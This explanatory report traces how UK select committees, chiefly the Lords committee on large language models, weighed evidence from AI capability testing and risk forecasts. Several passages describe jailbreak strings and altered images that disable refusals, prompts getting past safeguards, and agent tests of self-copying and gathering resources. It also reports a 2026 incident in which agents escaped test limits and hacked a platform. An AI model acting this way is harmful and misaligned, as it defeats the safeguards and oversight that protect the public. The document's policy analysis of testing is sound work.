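# How UK parliamentary committees have used evidence from frontier AI model testing

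## What are select committees, and what is a model evaluation?

Since 2022, committees of the UK Parliament have questioned companies, academics, officials and ministers about how dangerous the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models are. Witnesses have based some answers on their own judgement and others on tests, in which researchers give a model a harmful task under controlled conditions and record how far it gets.

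Three committees did most of this work. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee) inquired in 2023–24 into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Commons science committee) studied the governance of AI from 2022 to 2024. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Commons business committee) took up AI safety in autumn 2026, after AI systems escaped their test environments that summer. The government's own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

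### How a committee gathers evidence

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers (members of the House of Lords) that takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes reports. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, only backbenchers may sit on one, which excludes ministers, whips and ministers' parliamentary aides. Most of the relevant Commons committees have up to 11 members and examine the spending, policies and administration of a government department. Lords committees cover subjects instead, and peers have more time than MPs to examine them, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*.

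An inquiry usually starts with a call for evidence, a published list of questions that anyone may answer in writing. Members and their staff read the submissions and choose witnesses for the hearings, often because a submission interested them or because they see a gap in the evidence that the witness could fill. Some witnesses have made no written submission. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) lists academics, associations, ministers and people with personal experience as typical witnesses. On a disputed question such as whether AI could cause a catastrophe, the choice of witnesses determines which opinions appear in the transcript.

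Hearings are nearly always public and last up to two hours. Members ask questions, which witnesses answer without slides or presentations. This format is awkward for test results because witnesses tend to give the headline number aloud and provide the method and sample size later in a follow-up note, if at all. The committee normally publishes these notes as written evidence.

Transcripts appear on the committee's website a few days after the hearing. The questions are numbered, and reports cite them in footnotes. For example, "Q6–7" in a footnote to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) refers to the sixth and seventh questions of the hearing, so a reader can look up who said what. Written submissions have reference codes, such as LLM0081 for a submission to the Lords inquiry on large language models. Readers can therefore check whether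 a committee's claim comes from a test, a company's assurance or a professor's opinion.

The public record may hold less test evidence than members have seen, because committees typically do not publish classified or commercially confidential material, and results from unreleased models can easily be either. Witnesses have reasons to be frank. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, and parliamentary privilege means that nobody can bring civil or criminal proceedings against witnesses over what they formally tell a committee. This protection is useful to former employees of AI companies.

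MPs and peers are rarely specialists in machine learning, so a committee may appoint a specialist adviser. This is an outside expert, often an academic, whom the committee pays by the day. Chapman (2017), who advised a Lords committee on charities, listed the adviser's tasks as briefing the chairman and members, advising on the choice of witnesses, drafting possible questions, reading and assessing the evidence, and commenting on the draft report. An adviser can therefore influence almost every stage of an inquiry, but the committee decides the conclusions.

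### What a committee cannot do

A committee cannot pass laws and, according to House of Commons guidance, "can't require anyone to act"; it can only make recommendations. It has a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records", but that power does not extend to ministers, and the Institute for Government reports that it is generally accepted that committees cannot enforce it. In practice they rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment of refusing. Neither is certain to persuade a foreign company to cooperate, and the Commons business committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

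The Institute for Government lists select committees' powers as calling for people and documents, appointing advisers, travelling, and sharing papers with other committees. Committees do not test anything themselves, so members who want to know whether a model can write working malware have to ask somebody who has tested it.

Ministers owe the committee a formal written reply to its report, called the government response, which they either publish themselves or send to the committee to publish. The government has committed to replying within two months where possible, but often takes longer. It published its reply to the Commons science committee's interim report on AI after 77 days, and its reply to the Lords committee after 90 days. A general election interrupts this process in the Commons, because Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves, and their successors decide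 whether to continue unfinished work.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up AISI, defined evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties" in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). This broad definition covers whether someone could misuse a model, whether it harms society through bias or manipulation, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it might escape human control. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful.

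Many of AISI's tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find weaknesses in a computer system that the testers control, as Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported. The following example of such a test, including its numbers, is invented. The testers set up a server with a known security flaw and hide a short line of text, the flag, in a file that only the administrator can open. The model has an hour to retrieve the flag. The testers run the model on this task 50 times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It finds the flag in 35 runs, a success rate of 70%.

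That number alone is weak evidence of danger, since a novice with a search engine may be able to finish the same task. So the testers recruit 40 volunteers with no security training. Twenty get web search, and four of them (20%) find the flag. The other twenty get web search and the model, and twelve (60%) find it. The difference of 40 percentage points, which researchers call uplift, is the figure that matters for judging risk. If both groups had scored 60%, the model would have added nothing measurable.

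Chance alone could account for much of the 40-point gap because the groups are so small, and a standard 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 12 points to about 68. The result also covers only one task, which was built to be solvable. A hospital's network may not have the same flaw, and it may have staff who notice an intruder. The volunteers' success is evidence that the model gives novices real help with one step of an attack, but not that they could carry out the whole attack.

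A failed test is even harder to interpret. Suppose that only five of the twenty volunteers with the model had found the flag, compared with four without it. The same calculation gives a range from about 21 points worse to about 31 points better, so the test could not rule out a large benefit. A model may also fail because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. DSIT's paper uses the term "evaluation-capability gap" for the general problem of evaluators underestimating what a system can do. AISI's researchers try to narrow this gap by removing many of the restrictions that public versions carry, according to Eastern Eye. Their results therefore describe a model that ordinary users never use.

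"Pass" and "fail" are confusing words for model evaluations, because a model that passes a hacking task is more worrying than one that fails. DSIT said in its paper that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, that AISI will not label any system "safe", and that AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions. It also acknowledged that evaluations may not find the full extent of a model's capabilities or establish that safeguards work. The department hoped evaluations would provide an early warning system.

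A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score many models to compare them. A score of 85% on a cyber-security exam shows that a model has extensive knowledge of the subject, but not what a malicious person could do with the model. Model evaluations differ from benchmarks mostly in their design. Evaluators choose each task because it is a step towards a particular harm, and the better studies also compare people who have the model with people who don't. The distinction is blurry, since a set of capture-the-flag exercises with automatic marking is more or less a benchmark.

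An expert's forecast does not test what it predicts. "Within two years a novice with a chatbot will be able to shut down a power station" may be a well-informed judgement, but nobody has observed it happen. Forecasts can also build on test results. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI has measured the length of cyber task that models complete on their own. Using those measurements to predict next year's lengths is a forecast, and a witness can easily put the measurements and the forecast in one sentence.

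### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The government's testing body has had four names. Ministers announced it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name recognised its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued for a public tester in its first progress report, saying that without a neutral third party there was a risk of "AI companies marking their own homework".

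The Prime Minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. On 2 November, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the chair of the Lords committee, which was midway through its inquiry, that the taskforce was becoming the institute, a more permanent body (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). DSIT published its paper on the institute's functions the same day. The taskforce's research team became the institute's initial core, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

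The body got its latest name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, the UK government (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The initials stayed the same, so "AISI" means the same organisation in documents from either period.

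The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also moved within government. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and folded its remit into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's page on the government website places it in the Cabinet Office instead. The Commons business committee examines the new department, so AISI is outside its formal remit, although AISI appeared before it in October 2026.

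Throughout these changes, AISI has had no power to make a company hand over a model. DSIT's founding paper states that AISI is not a regulator and that its work depends on access to frontier systems, which companies had pledged to give. Three years later, AISI was still receiving models before release "under voluntary agreements", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though access has not always been smooth. Ministers had not introduced a new regulatory framework for AI by October 2026, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs.

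### The inquiries in order

The government founded AISI while both 2022–24 inquiries were under way. The Commons science committee published its interim report two months earlier, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, so no AISI result can have informed it. UK Parliament's *Large language models* shows that the Lords committee reported three months after the founding, so the institute had little time to produce results before then. Parliament's records list the Lords inquiry as open until November 2024, but only because correspondence with the department continued.

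The work of autumn 2026 began when Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about a July incident in which agents from the developer OpenAI escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Commons business committee then opened a long-term inquiry with a day of hearings (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Finally, Prime Minister Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees and, as the Hansard Society explains, takes evidence from the Prime Minister. He appeared on the day his office published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026) (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the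 world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

| Date | Committee | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | Commons science committee | Opens inquiry into the governance of AI |
| 7 July 2023 | Lords committee | Opens inquiry into large language models |
| 31 August 2023 | Commons science committee | Publishes interim report |
| 16 November 2023 | Commons science committee | Publishes government response to interim report |
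| 2 February 2024 | Lords committee | Publishes report, *Large language models and generative AI* |
| 2 May 2024 | Lords committee | Government response appears |
| 28 May 2024 | Commons science committee | Publishes final report; inquiry closes |
| 4 September 2026 | Commons science committee | Chair writes to the AI minister about the Hugging Face incident |
| 13 October 2026 | Commons business committee | Hears former and current AI company staff, AISI and officials |
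| 18 November 2026 | Commons business committee | Publishes *Guardrails for growth* |
| 30 November 2026 | Liaison Committee | Questions the Prime Minister |

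## What was the Lords committee told about testing large language models?

The Lords committee held 13 evidence sessions between 12 September and 28 November 2023. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It wanted to know how language models would develop over the next three years and what the government should do about it. Much of the evidence was therefore about copyright, competition and regulators, and only part was about tests. The deadline for submissions was 5 September 2023, according to UK Parliament, so organisations that met it wrote two months before AISI existed.

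Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was the inquiry's specialist adviser. He was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute and sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a software firm. Both organisations gave evidence to the inquiry, and Mind Foundry warned against "ill-conceived and strict regulation". The committee published these interests. Wooldridge had agreed with the Turing Institute not to disclose information about the inquiry and to avoid policy work on its core topics while it lasted.

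Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta sent witnesses to the committee's hearings. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sent only a written submission, and Anthropic, another leading developer, is not on the witness list, so peers could not question either company at a hearing about how it tested its models. The nine witnesses below gave most of the oral evidence on testing, and six of them had a commercial interest in the subject.

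| Witness | Questions | Post | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Q1–11 | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce | Investor in AI companies, selling holdings that fell within the Taskforce's scope |
| Ben Brooks | Q1–11 | Head of public policy, Stability AI | Employer releases open models, which anyone can download |
| Stuart Russell | Q21–28 | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | None stated at the hearing |
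| Phil Blunsom | Q21–28 | Professor, Oxford; chief scientist, Cohere | Employer builds and sells language models |
| Chris Anley | Q21–28 | Chief scientist, NCC Group | Employer sells cyber security services |
| Lyric Jain | Q21–28 | Founder and chief executive, Logically | Firm sells counter-disinformation services |
| John McDermid | Q64–72 | Professor of safety-critical systems, York | Chairman of Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for safety-critical software |
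| Angela McLean | Q112–129 | Government Chief Scientific Adviser | None stated at the hearing |
| Viscount Camrose | Q130–145 | Minister for AI | None stated at the hearing |

### Developers testing their own models

Hogarth appeared at the first hearing, 11 weeks after he took the job. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September, he explained how safety testing worked at the time. OpenAI had tested GPT-4, then its most capable model, and published a "system card" summarising the tests and explaining why it thought release was appropriate. Google DeepMind had done something similar for AlphaFold, its protein-folding model. Hogarth called these efforts earnest but said the arrangement was untenable, and he repeated the argument about homework from his Taskforce's progress report.

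The Taskforce could not yet check the companies' work. When Hogarth arrived, the department had one researcher with a machine-learning background, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. By September he had recruited ten people with frontier expertise, whom companies would have paid ten times as much to stay. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a committee member, pointed out that his advisory board had no ethicist and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth replied that he was pairing AI researchers with the state's existing experts on cyber and biological attacks, and that the team would address other risks later. He described what his team would test but gave no results.

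He instead based his evidence about danger on the growth in computing power. He said developers had increased the computing power available to a model 100-million-fold in a decade and might increase it up to a million-fold in the next. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024, up from one when OpenAI trained it. His claim that more computing power would lead to "breathtaking capabilities" was a forecast.

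Brooks told the committee that methods for measuring reliability were "very underdeveloped" and that there were no good benchmarks for sensitive settings such as hospitals. He said some evaluation consisted of specialists playing with a model. At an event in Las Vegas the previous month, researchers had sent hundreds of thousands of messages to models, including one of Stability AI's, to provoke unsafe behaviour. Developers also gave their models professional exams, but he did not think these were well-developed tests.

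He wanted regulators to set minimum performance standards for products such as a financial-advice chatbot. For the largest models, he expected an evaluation before release to look for unforeseen abilities, such as helping to make a dangerous biological molecule. This conceded little on his company's behalf, because the burden would have fallen mostly on his competitors. By his own account, only two to four companies, all around San Francisco, were building frontier models.

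OpenAI made a similar admission in writing. It told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that work was under way to evaluate "dangerous capabilities", but that "science-based measurements of frontier system risks" were "still nascent". This came from the company that had published the system card Hogarth described. A developer might have preferred to sound more confident in its own tests, which makes the admission credible. It also suits a developer in one respect, since legislators will struggle to write a strict safety threshold into law if nobody can measure the risk. (OpenAI's submission is LLM0113. One of the committee's footnotes gives it as LLM0013, which is the reference for a different organisation's evidence.)

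### Whether models add new dangers

A week later the committee asked four witnesses about risk. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September, the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, began by asking whether language models posed a limited risk or an existential one, meaning a risk of human extinction. Blunsom put them in the limited category, which included disinformation, crime and threats to national security. Russell did not entirely disagree about the models of the time. He said they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a system would seem to need to overcome human resistance.

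Russell used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to explain the gap. AlphaGo plans 60 to 80 moves ahead. With the same number of steps, a robot that sends its motors a command every millisecond would plan less than a tenth of a second ahead. People manage because they plan at several levels, deciding to attend a hearing and only later which foot to move first. Researchers were trying to get machines to plan this way too. Some of Russell's colleagues thought that there might be as little as five years left to prepare, while he "could not say with any certainty" that it would take more than 20. Neither he nor Blunsom cited a test for these views, and they disagreed mainly about future models, which nobody could test.

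Anley's firm, NCC Group, responds to many security incidents, and he reported "little to no direct evidence" of AI in them. Its research into other incidents found anecdotes about fake emails, fake websites and cloned voices. The firm had also studied how attackers might use language models and found small gains in efficiency and capability. Anley judged the overall increase in risk "small to moderate", but worth watching because ransomware had already made the background risk so high.

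This was the most useful testimony on uplift, meaning whether models added anything to what attackers could already do. Anley also played down the threat, although security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate it. But he gave no numbers or methods for the firm's research. The lack of AI in the incident files is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a fraudulent email written by a chatbot may look no different from one written by a person.

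Jain was more alarmed. Logically had been tracking what looked like the use of language models in state-backed disinformation campaigns for about two years and had seen a significant rise in the previous six months. He said that the Russian campaign around the 2016 US presidential election had cost $10 million to $20 million, and that experts believed someone could now replicate it for about $1,000. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report presented this as Jain's own estimate, without mentioning the unnamed experts.

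The $1,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Jain's other evidence to the committee. He said that creating content and testing messages took 60% to 80% of the 2016 budget, and that software could now automate this work. Even if automation made this work free, the remaining 20% to 40% would still cost between $2 million and $8 million. The $1,000 may cover only generating the text, or Jain may have thought that the other costs had also collapsed. No member asked him how he reached the figure.

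### Whether the safeguards hold

Russell told the Communications and Digital Committee that training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests was like telling the system "Bad dog" until it stops answering. He said this was not very effective, because researchers, including his own group, had found a string of unintelligible characters that disabled the refusals when placed before a question. A picture of the Eiffel Tower with invisible alterations had the same effect, and the system would then answer any question its developer had trained it to refuse.

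Russell had first-hand knowledge of these experiments. One working bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, but he did not give a success rate, which would have shown how reliably it fails. He also argued that developers were trying to make AI systems safe after building them, when they should be designing safe systems from the start. The Eiffel Tower picture supports this argument but does not prove it.

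Jain told the committee that his company, Logically, had sent a random sample of disinformation prompts to models that were supposed to have safeguards, and that 85% got through. The committee later reported this as safeguards stopping only 15% of such prompts. Jain did not say at the hearing how many prompts there were, which models received them or how his staff decided that one had succeeded. If the sample was small, the true rate is very uncertain. For example, 17 successes out of 20 prompts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Even a precise figure would show only how often the models complied, not whether their output would persuade anyone. Logically also had a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against disinformation.

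The companies disagreed about what to conclude from weak safeguards, and their positions matched their businesses. Google DeepMind, which kept its most capable models closed, wrote that once a model is openly available, people can circumvent any safeguard and the model's spread is irreversible. Brooks, whose company releases open models, told the Communications and Digital Committee that open models are easier to check, because a hospital can inspect one before using it. Both points can be true, since outsiders can test an open model more easily, but a failed test is harder to act on because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

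Russell wanted testing to have legal consequences. He suggested "red lines" for behaviour such as a system copying itself, breaking into another computer or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A model that crossed one in testing would be disqualified, and one that crossed it after release would be recalled immediately, just as regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The developer would have to prove that its system was safe, as the builder of a nuclear power station must. Russell doubted that any developer could guarantee that its model would not copy itself.

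Anley preferred to start with the government's existing plan to rely on regulators that already knew their sectors, and to add outside validation and some benchmarking of safety and security. In the longer term, he thought governments should discuss when to stop regulating AI as a product and start treating it as an offensive capability, like the technologies that export controls already cover. That would also require a test, which he did not propose.

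### The missing warning signs

McDermid told the Communications and Digital Committee that makers of civil aviation software design it so that engineers can detect a fault and fix it quickly. As an example, the committee's report cites the 2014 failure of the UK's air traffic control system, when engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe that this kind of analysis was possible yet for language models, and he wanted it to be a research priority. Engineers can find the faulty instruction in a conventional program because a person wrote the instructions and can read them. A language model's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training, and nobody can reliably trace an answer back through them.

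At the same session, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that complex social issues are "frankly impossible" to quantify or robustly evaluate. She was warning about harms such as discrimination, for which there may be no agreed right answer to test against.

On 19 September a member asked Jain whether there were any early warning indicators for major risks. He listed the false stories he expected at the next elections, such as messages telling voters that their polling station had moved. The committee asked McLean the same question on 28 November. She said that catastrophic AI risks could not have such indicators yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from the present to the catastrophe (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, afternoon of 28 November 2023).

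McLean, an expert on epidemics, compared the problem with a case of swine flu reported the day before. She could spell out everything that would have to happen for that case to become a pandemic. Health officials can then decide what to watch for, such as infections among people who have had no contact with pigs. With AI, nobody had agreed on the steps that would lead to a disaster, so nobody could say which test result would mean one was close. She said finding out was part of AISI's job.

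She also criticised the quality of the science. She said AISI would need to design its experiments properly and insist on reproducibility, meaning that other researchers can repeat an experiment and get the same result. Reproducibility, she said, was "not a tradition of this part of science". She told peers about an experiment, in a field she did not name, that she had rejected immediately. It had no replicates, and every treatment was different, so nobody could interpret the results. She thought researchers were better at measuring misinformation, but not very good at measuring how accurate the models were. She also said that no AI tests came close to even the first stage of a medical trial.

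The committee could not see some of the government's work. McLean said research on what bad actors might do with AI would continue "behind wires", which suggests a classified setting. Her answer did not make clear whether this research included tests of models.

### What AISI had to show

Camrose and two officials answered questions about AISI, then about a month old, an hour after McLean appeared. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the ministerial session, Camrose said its three purposes were to evaluate frontier systems, carry out and support basic safety research, and exchange information with other countries. When he said in its defence that it was new, Baroness Harding replied that this was because the government had changed the institute's name twice.

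Asked what AISI had delivered, Camrose listed preparations for the next AI safety summit, in South Korea, and talks with the United States and Singapore. He said AISI was also recruiting staff, appointing a chief executive and hosting an international report on the state of AI science. He described its evaluation work as "continuing" but did not mention any results. He estimated its budget at £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total, most of which would pay for people, computing power and secure premises.

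His official Sam Cannicott said more directly that the work of evaluating frontier models and understanding the harm they could do "at the moment really only sits in the hands of industry", a situation Hogarth had called untenable 11 weeks earlier. Cannicott said AISI was building the capability to take an independent view and would also test for harms to society, such as manipulation.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee followed up by letter, and Camrose replied on 16 January 2024. According to the committee, the government listed research by AISI among its work on cyber risks but declined to say whether it was expanding its measures against those risks. The committee sent its report to the printers on 29 January. The report's pages on catastrophic risk cite no AISI test result, and neither Hogarth nor Camrose had offered one.

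### The studies that the committee cited

The committee had no results from the government, so it took its examples of what models could do from published research. Three of the papers in its footnotes describe experiments with language models.

Soice et al. (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training investigated whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens, outlined how a laboratory might produce them, named suppliers unlikely to check orders, and recommended hiring outside specialists for the difficult work. The paper concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists identified them, even to people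 with little laboratory training.

The exercise showed that chatbots on the market in 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners in some detail despite their safety training, which agrees with Russell's testimony. It cannot measure uplift because it had no comparison group working with a search engine alone. It involved a single class for one hour, and nobody tried any of the advice in a laboratory, where a novice would meet most of the practical obstacles.

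The committee reported the findings as evidence of what models "can already" do, without mentioning that they came from a classroom exercise. It added in the same paragraph that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

It cited *ChemCrow* (2023), by Bran, Cox, Schilter and colleagues, for that caveat. The researchers connected GPT-4 to more than a dozen specialist chemistry tools, such as software that plans reactions, and gave the combined system chemistry tasks. The study was not a safety test. The system planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts on automated laboratory equipment, and helped to discover a new light-absorbing compound. Expert chemists generally preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 without the tools. When the researchers had GPT-4 mark the answers, it could not distinguish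 clearly wrong answers from good ones, which is a reason for caution about automating the marking of evaluations.

The ChemCrow paper discussed misuse but did not measure it, and it did not test how much the system would help novices. The study fits the committee's point about facilities, since ChemCrow needed an automated laboratory to make anything. It fits the point about expertise less well, because the system did some of the planning that normally requires a trained chemist.

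The committee had thinner evidence on advanced cyber tools. In a footnote to its forecast that the next generation of models might be capable of much more advanced malicious activity, it cited a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, about a possible breakthrough at OpenAI. In another footnote it recorded the government's own forecast that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

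*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato, Du and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the dangerous-capability evaluations that AISI was planning. The researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose founder, Paul Christiano, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. They tested whether a model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and adapt to obstacles. Russell thought no developer could guarantee that a model would not do similar things. The researchers built four agents by linking GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools that let the models act on a computer, and gave them 12 tasks of increasing difficulty. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on the harder ones.

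The researchers warned against taking much comfort from their agents' failure. They thought that further training of the same models could produce substantially more competent agents. They also said their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which they recommended testing during training as well as afterwards. They had tested only four simple agents, so the models could have been capable of considerably more than the tests showed. The committee passed on most of this caution. It wrote that such capabilities "do not yet exist" according to recent research, that work on the components was already under way and that sudden leaps were possible. The claim that the capabilities do not yet exist is somewhat stronger than the experiment allows, since the researchers had shown only that their own four agents failed.

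## How did the Lords committee weigh catastrophic and existential risk?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had no results from AISI and only a few published experiments when it decided how worried ministers should be. It gave its answer in chapter 5 of its report of 2 February 2024, beginning with the obstacles: an extensive literature, no agreed definitions, hype about rapid progress, and organisations with a possible interest in "emphasising or downplaying risk".

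### A scale for harm

The committee used a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face, because other bodies described AI risks inconsistently. It said its use of the scale was approximate.

| Risk level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
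| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The scale measures only how bad an event would be, so the committee described likelihood in words. The register covers the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for other risks. The committee mostly looked three years ahead, the period its inquiry covered. It treated existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, as a separate category outside the table.

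The committee did not define catastrophe, its top threshold, consistently. Paragraph 130 set it at more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, while paragraph 140, in the conclusion, set it at thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds of damage. If hackers disabled the banking system for a fortnight, costing £20 billion but killing nobody, that would be a catastrophe under paragraph 130 but not under paragraph 140. The committee used the second definition for its forecast, and because that definition describes a rarer event, predicting that no such event will happen is safer.

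### The risks it expected first

The committee thought that language models would mostly help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do more of what they already did. It expected the most immediate security risks over three years to have "minor to moderate" impacts, which on the borrowed scale means at most 200 deaths or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It named four of these risks and gave each a "reasonable worst case", a bad but plausible outcome.

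The worst case for cyber attacks was that more of them would succeed against public services or national infrastructure. The committee compared this with the 2017 WannaCry attack, which affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. The worst case for terrorism was a rise in attacks directly caused by generated propaganda or weapons instructions. Terrorists had killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021. The committee also feared that synthetic images of child sexual abuse would overwhelm the police, and that disinformation would cause long-term national disagreement over whether an election result was valid.

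WannaCry and the terrorism deaths fit the scale, since WannaCry was a "limited" event by cost and 93 deaths would be "moderate" even if they had all happened on one day. The scale is poorly suited to the other two harms. A disputed election might cause no deaths and have no measurable cost, so the table would rank it below a fire that killed ten people. The committee called its ratings indicative but did not explain how it had rated harms that involve neither deaths nor money.

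### Three routes to catastrophe

The committee outlined three scenarios that it considered among the most plausible. In the first, a model lowers the barriers to releasing a chemical or biological agent, and a terrorist group or hostile state releases one. For this scenario, the committee relied on the MIT classroom exercise and added its caveat about expertise, materials and facilities.

The second scenario involves destructive cyber tools. More advanced models might form part of systems that improve and, to a degree, copy themselves. These systems could then move around the internet semi-autonomously, carry out sophisticated attacks and use payment systems. Based on agent tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the committee wrote that these capabilities did not yet exist.

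The third scenario can happen without an attacker. An operator connects a model to the systems that run water, gas or electricity, or to military planning software, either directly or through a supplier's product. The model then fails suddenly, causing an outage or a security lapse. Engineers struggle to fix the problem because nobody can trace how the model reached its output.

A dangerous-capability evaluation can provide evidence about the first two scenarios but little about the third, which depends on the model's reliability and on whether a utility company decides to use it. The committee could also influence that decision, and in chapter 4 it advised that it was too early to consider language models for critical national infrastructure.

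The committee treated the spread of open models as a separate danger that could make misuse more likely. Developers could already train some of these models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. The committee thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked AISI to develop ways to identify and track released models, and to review how far it was safe to publish their code, weights (the numerical settings learned in training) and training data.

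### From "does not yet exist" to "not likely"

The committee expressed its forecasts with slightly different wording in the discussion, the conclusions and the summary.

| Place in the report | Harm | Period | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 131, discussion | Catastrophic | Three years | "less likely", but "should not be ruled out" |
| Paragraph 140, conclusion | Catastrophic | Three years | "not likely", "though this cannot be ruled out" |
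| Paragraph 154, discussion | Existential | No limit | "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" |
| Paragraph 154, discussion | Existential | Three years | "almost certain" not to occur |
| Paragraph 154, discussion | Existential | Ten years | "seems highly likely" not to materialise |
| Paragraph 155, conclusion | Existential | Three years, ten years | "almost certain" not to happen, "highly likely" not to happen |
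| Executive summary | Catastrophic | Three years | "not likely", but "cannot be ruled out" |
| Executive summary | Existential | None given | Concerns are "exaggerated" |

"Not likely" is a firmer claim than "less likely", which only compares the event with something else, presumably the near-term risks. An event with a 55% chance is less likely than one with a 60% chance, but it will still probably happen. The paragraphs between the two statements describe the scenarios, the missing warning indicators and the weakness of safeguards. They contain little to justify the firmer wording, apart from the caveat about what a biological attacker would need and the claim that autonomous hacking abilities did not exist.

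Paragraph 131 cites "the majority of our evidence". Its footnote lists two questions from the September hearing on risk and written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and DSIT. Three of the five submissions came from companies with a stake in frontier models, and DSIT had its own policy to defend. Their agreement may be informative, but counting submissions does not give a probability, because witnesses are not a random sample of experts and many rely on the same public information.

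The committee reasoned that because models lacked certain capabilities today, they were not likely to have them within three years. That inference required a view on how fast models were improving, which the committee thought nobody could tell. In chapter 2 it wrote that there was "not a predictable relationship" between what developers put into models and how well the models solve problems. It saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps, and in its opening chapter it thought that models might far surpass the best current ones within the same three years.

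The caveat in paragraph 140 also weakens the forecast. The committee would not rule out a catastrophe "as next generation capabilities become clearer and open access models more widespread", and it predicted that the second of these conditions, the spread of open models, would occur over the next three years.

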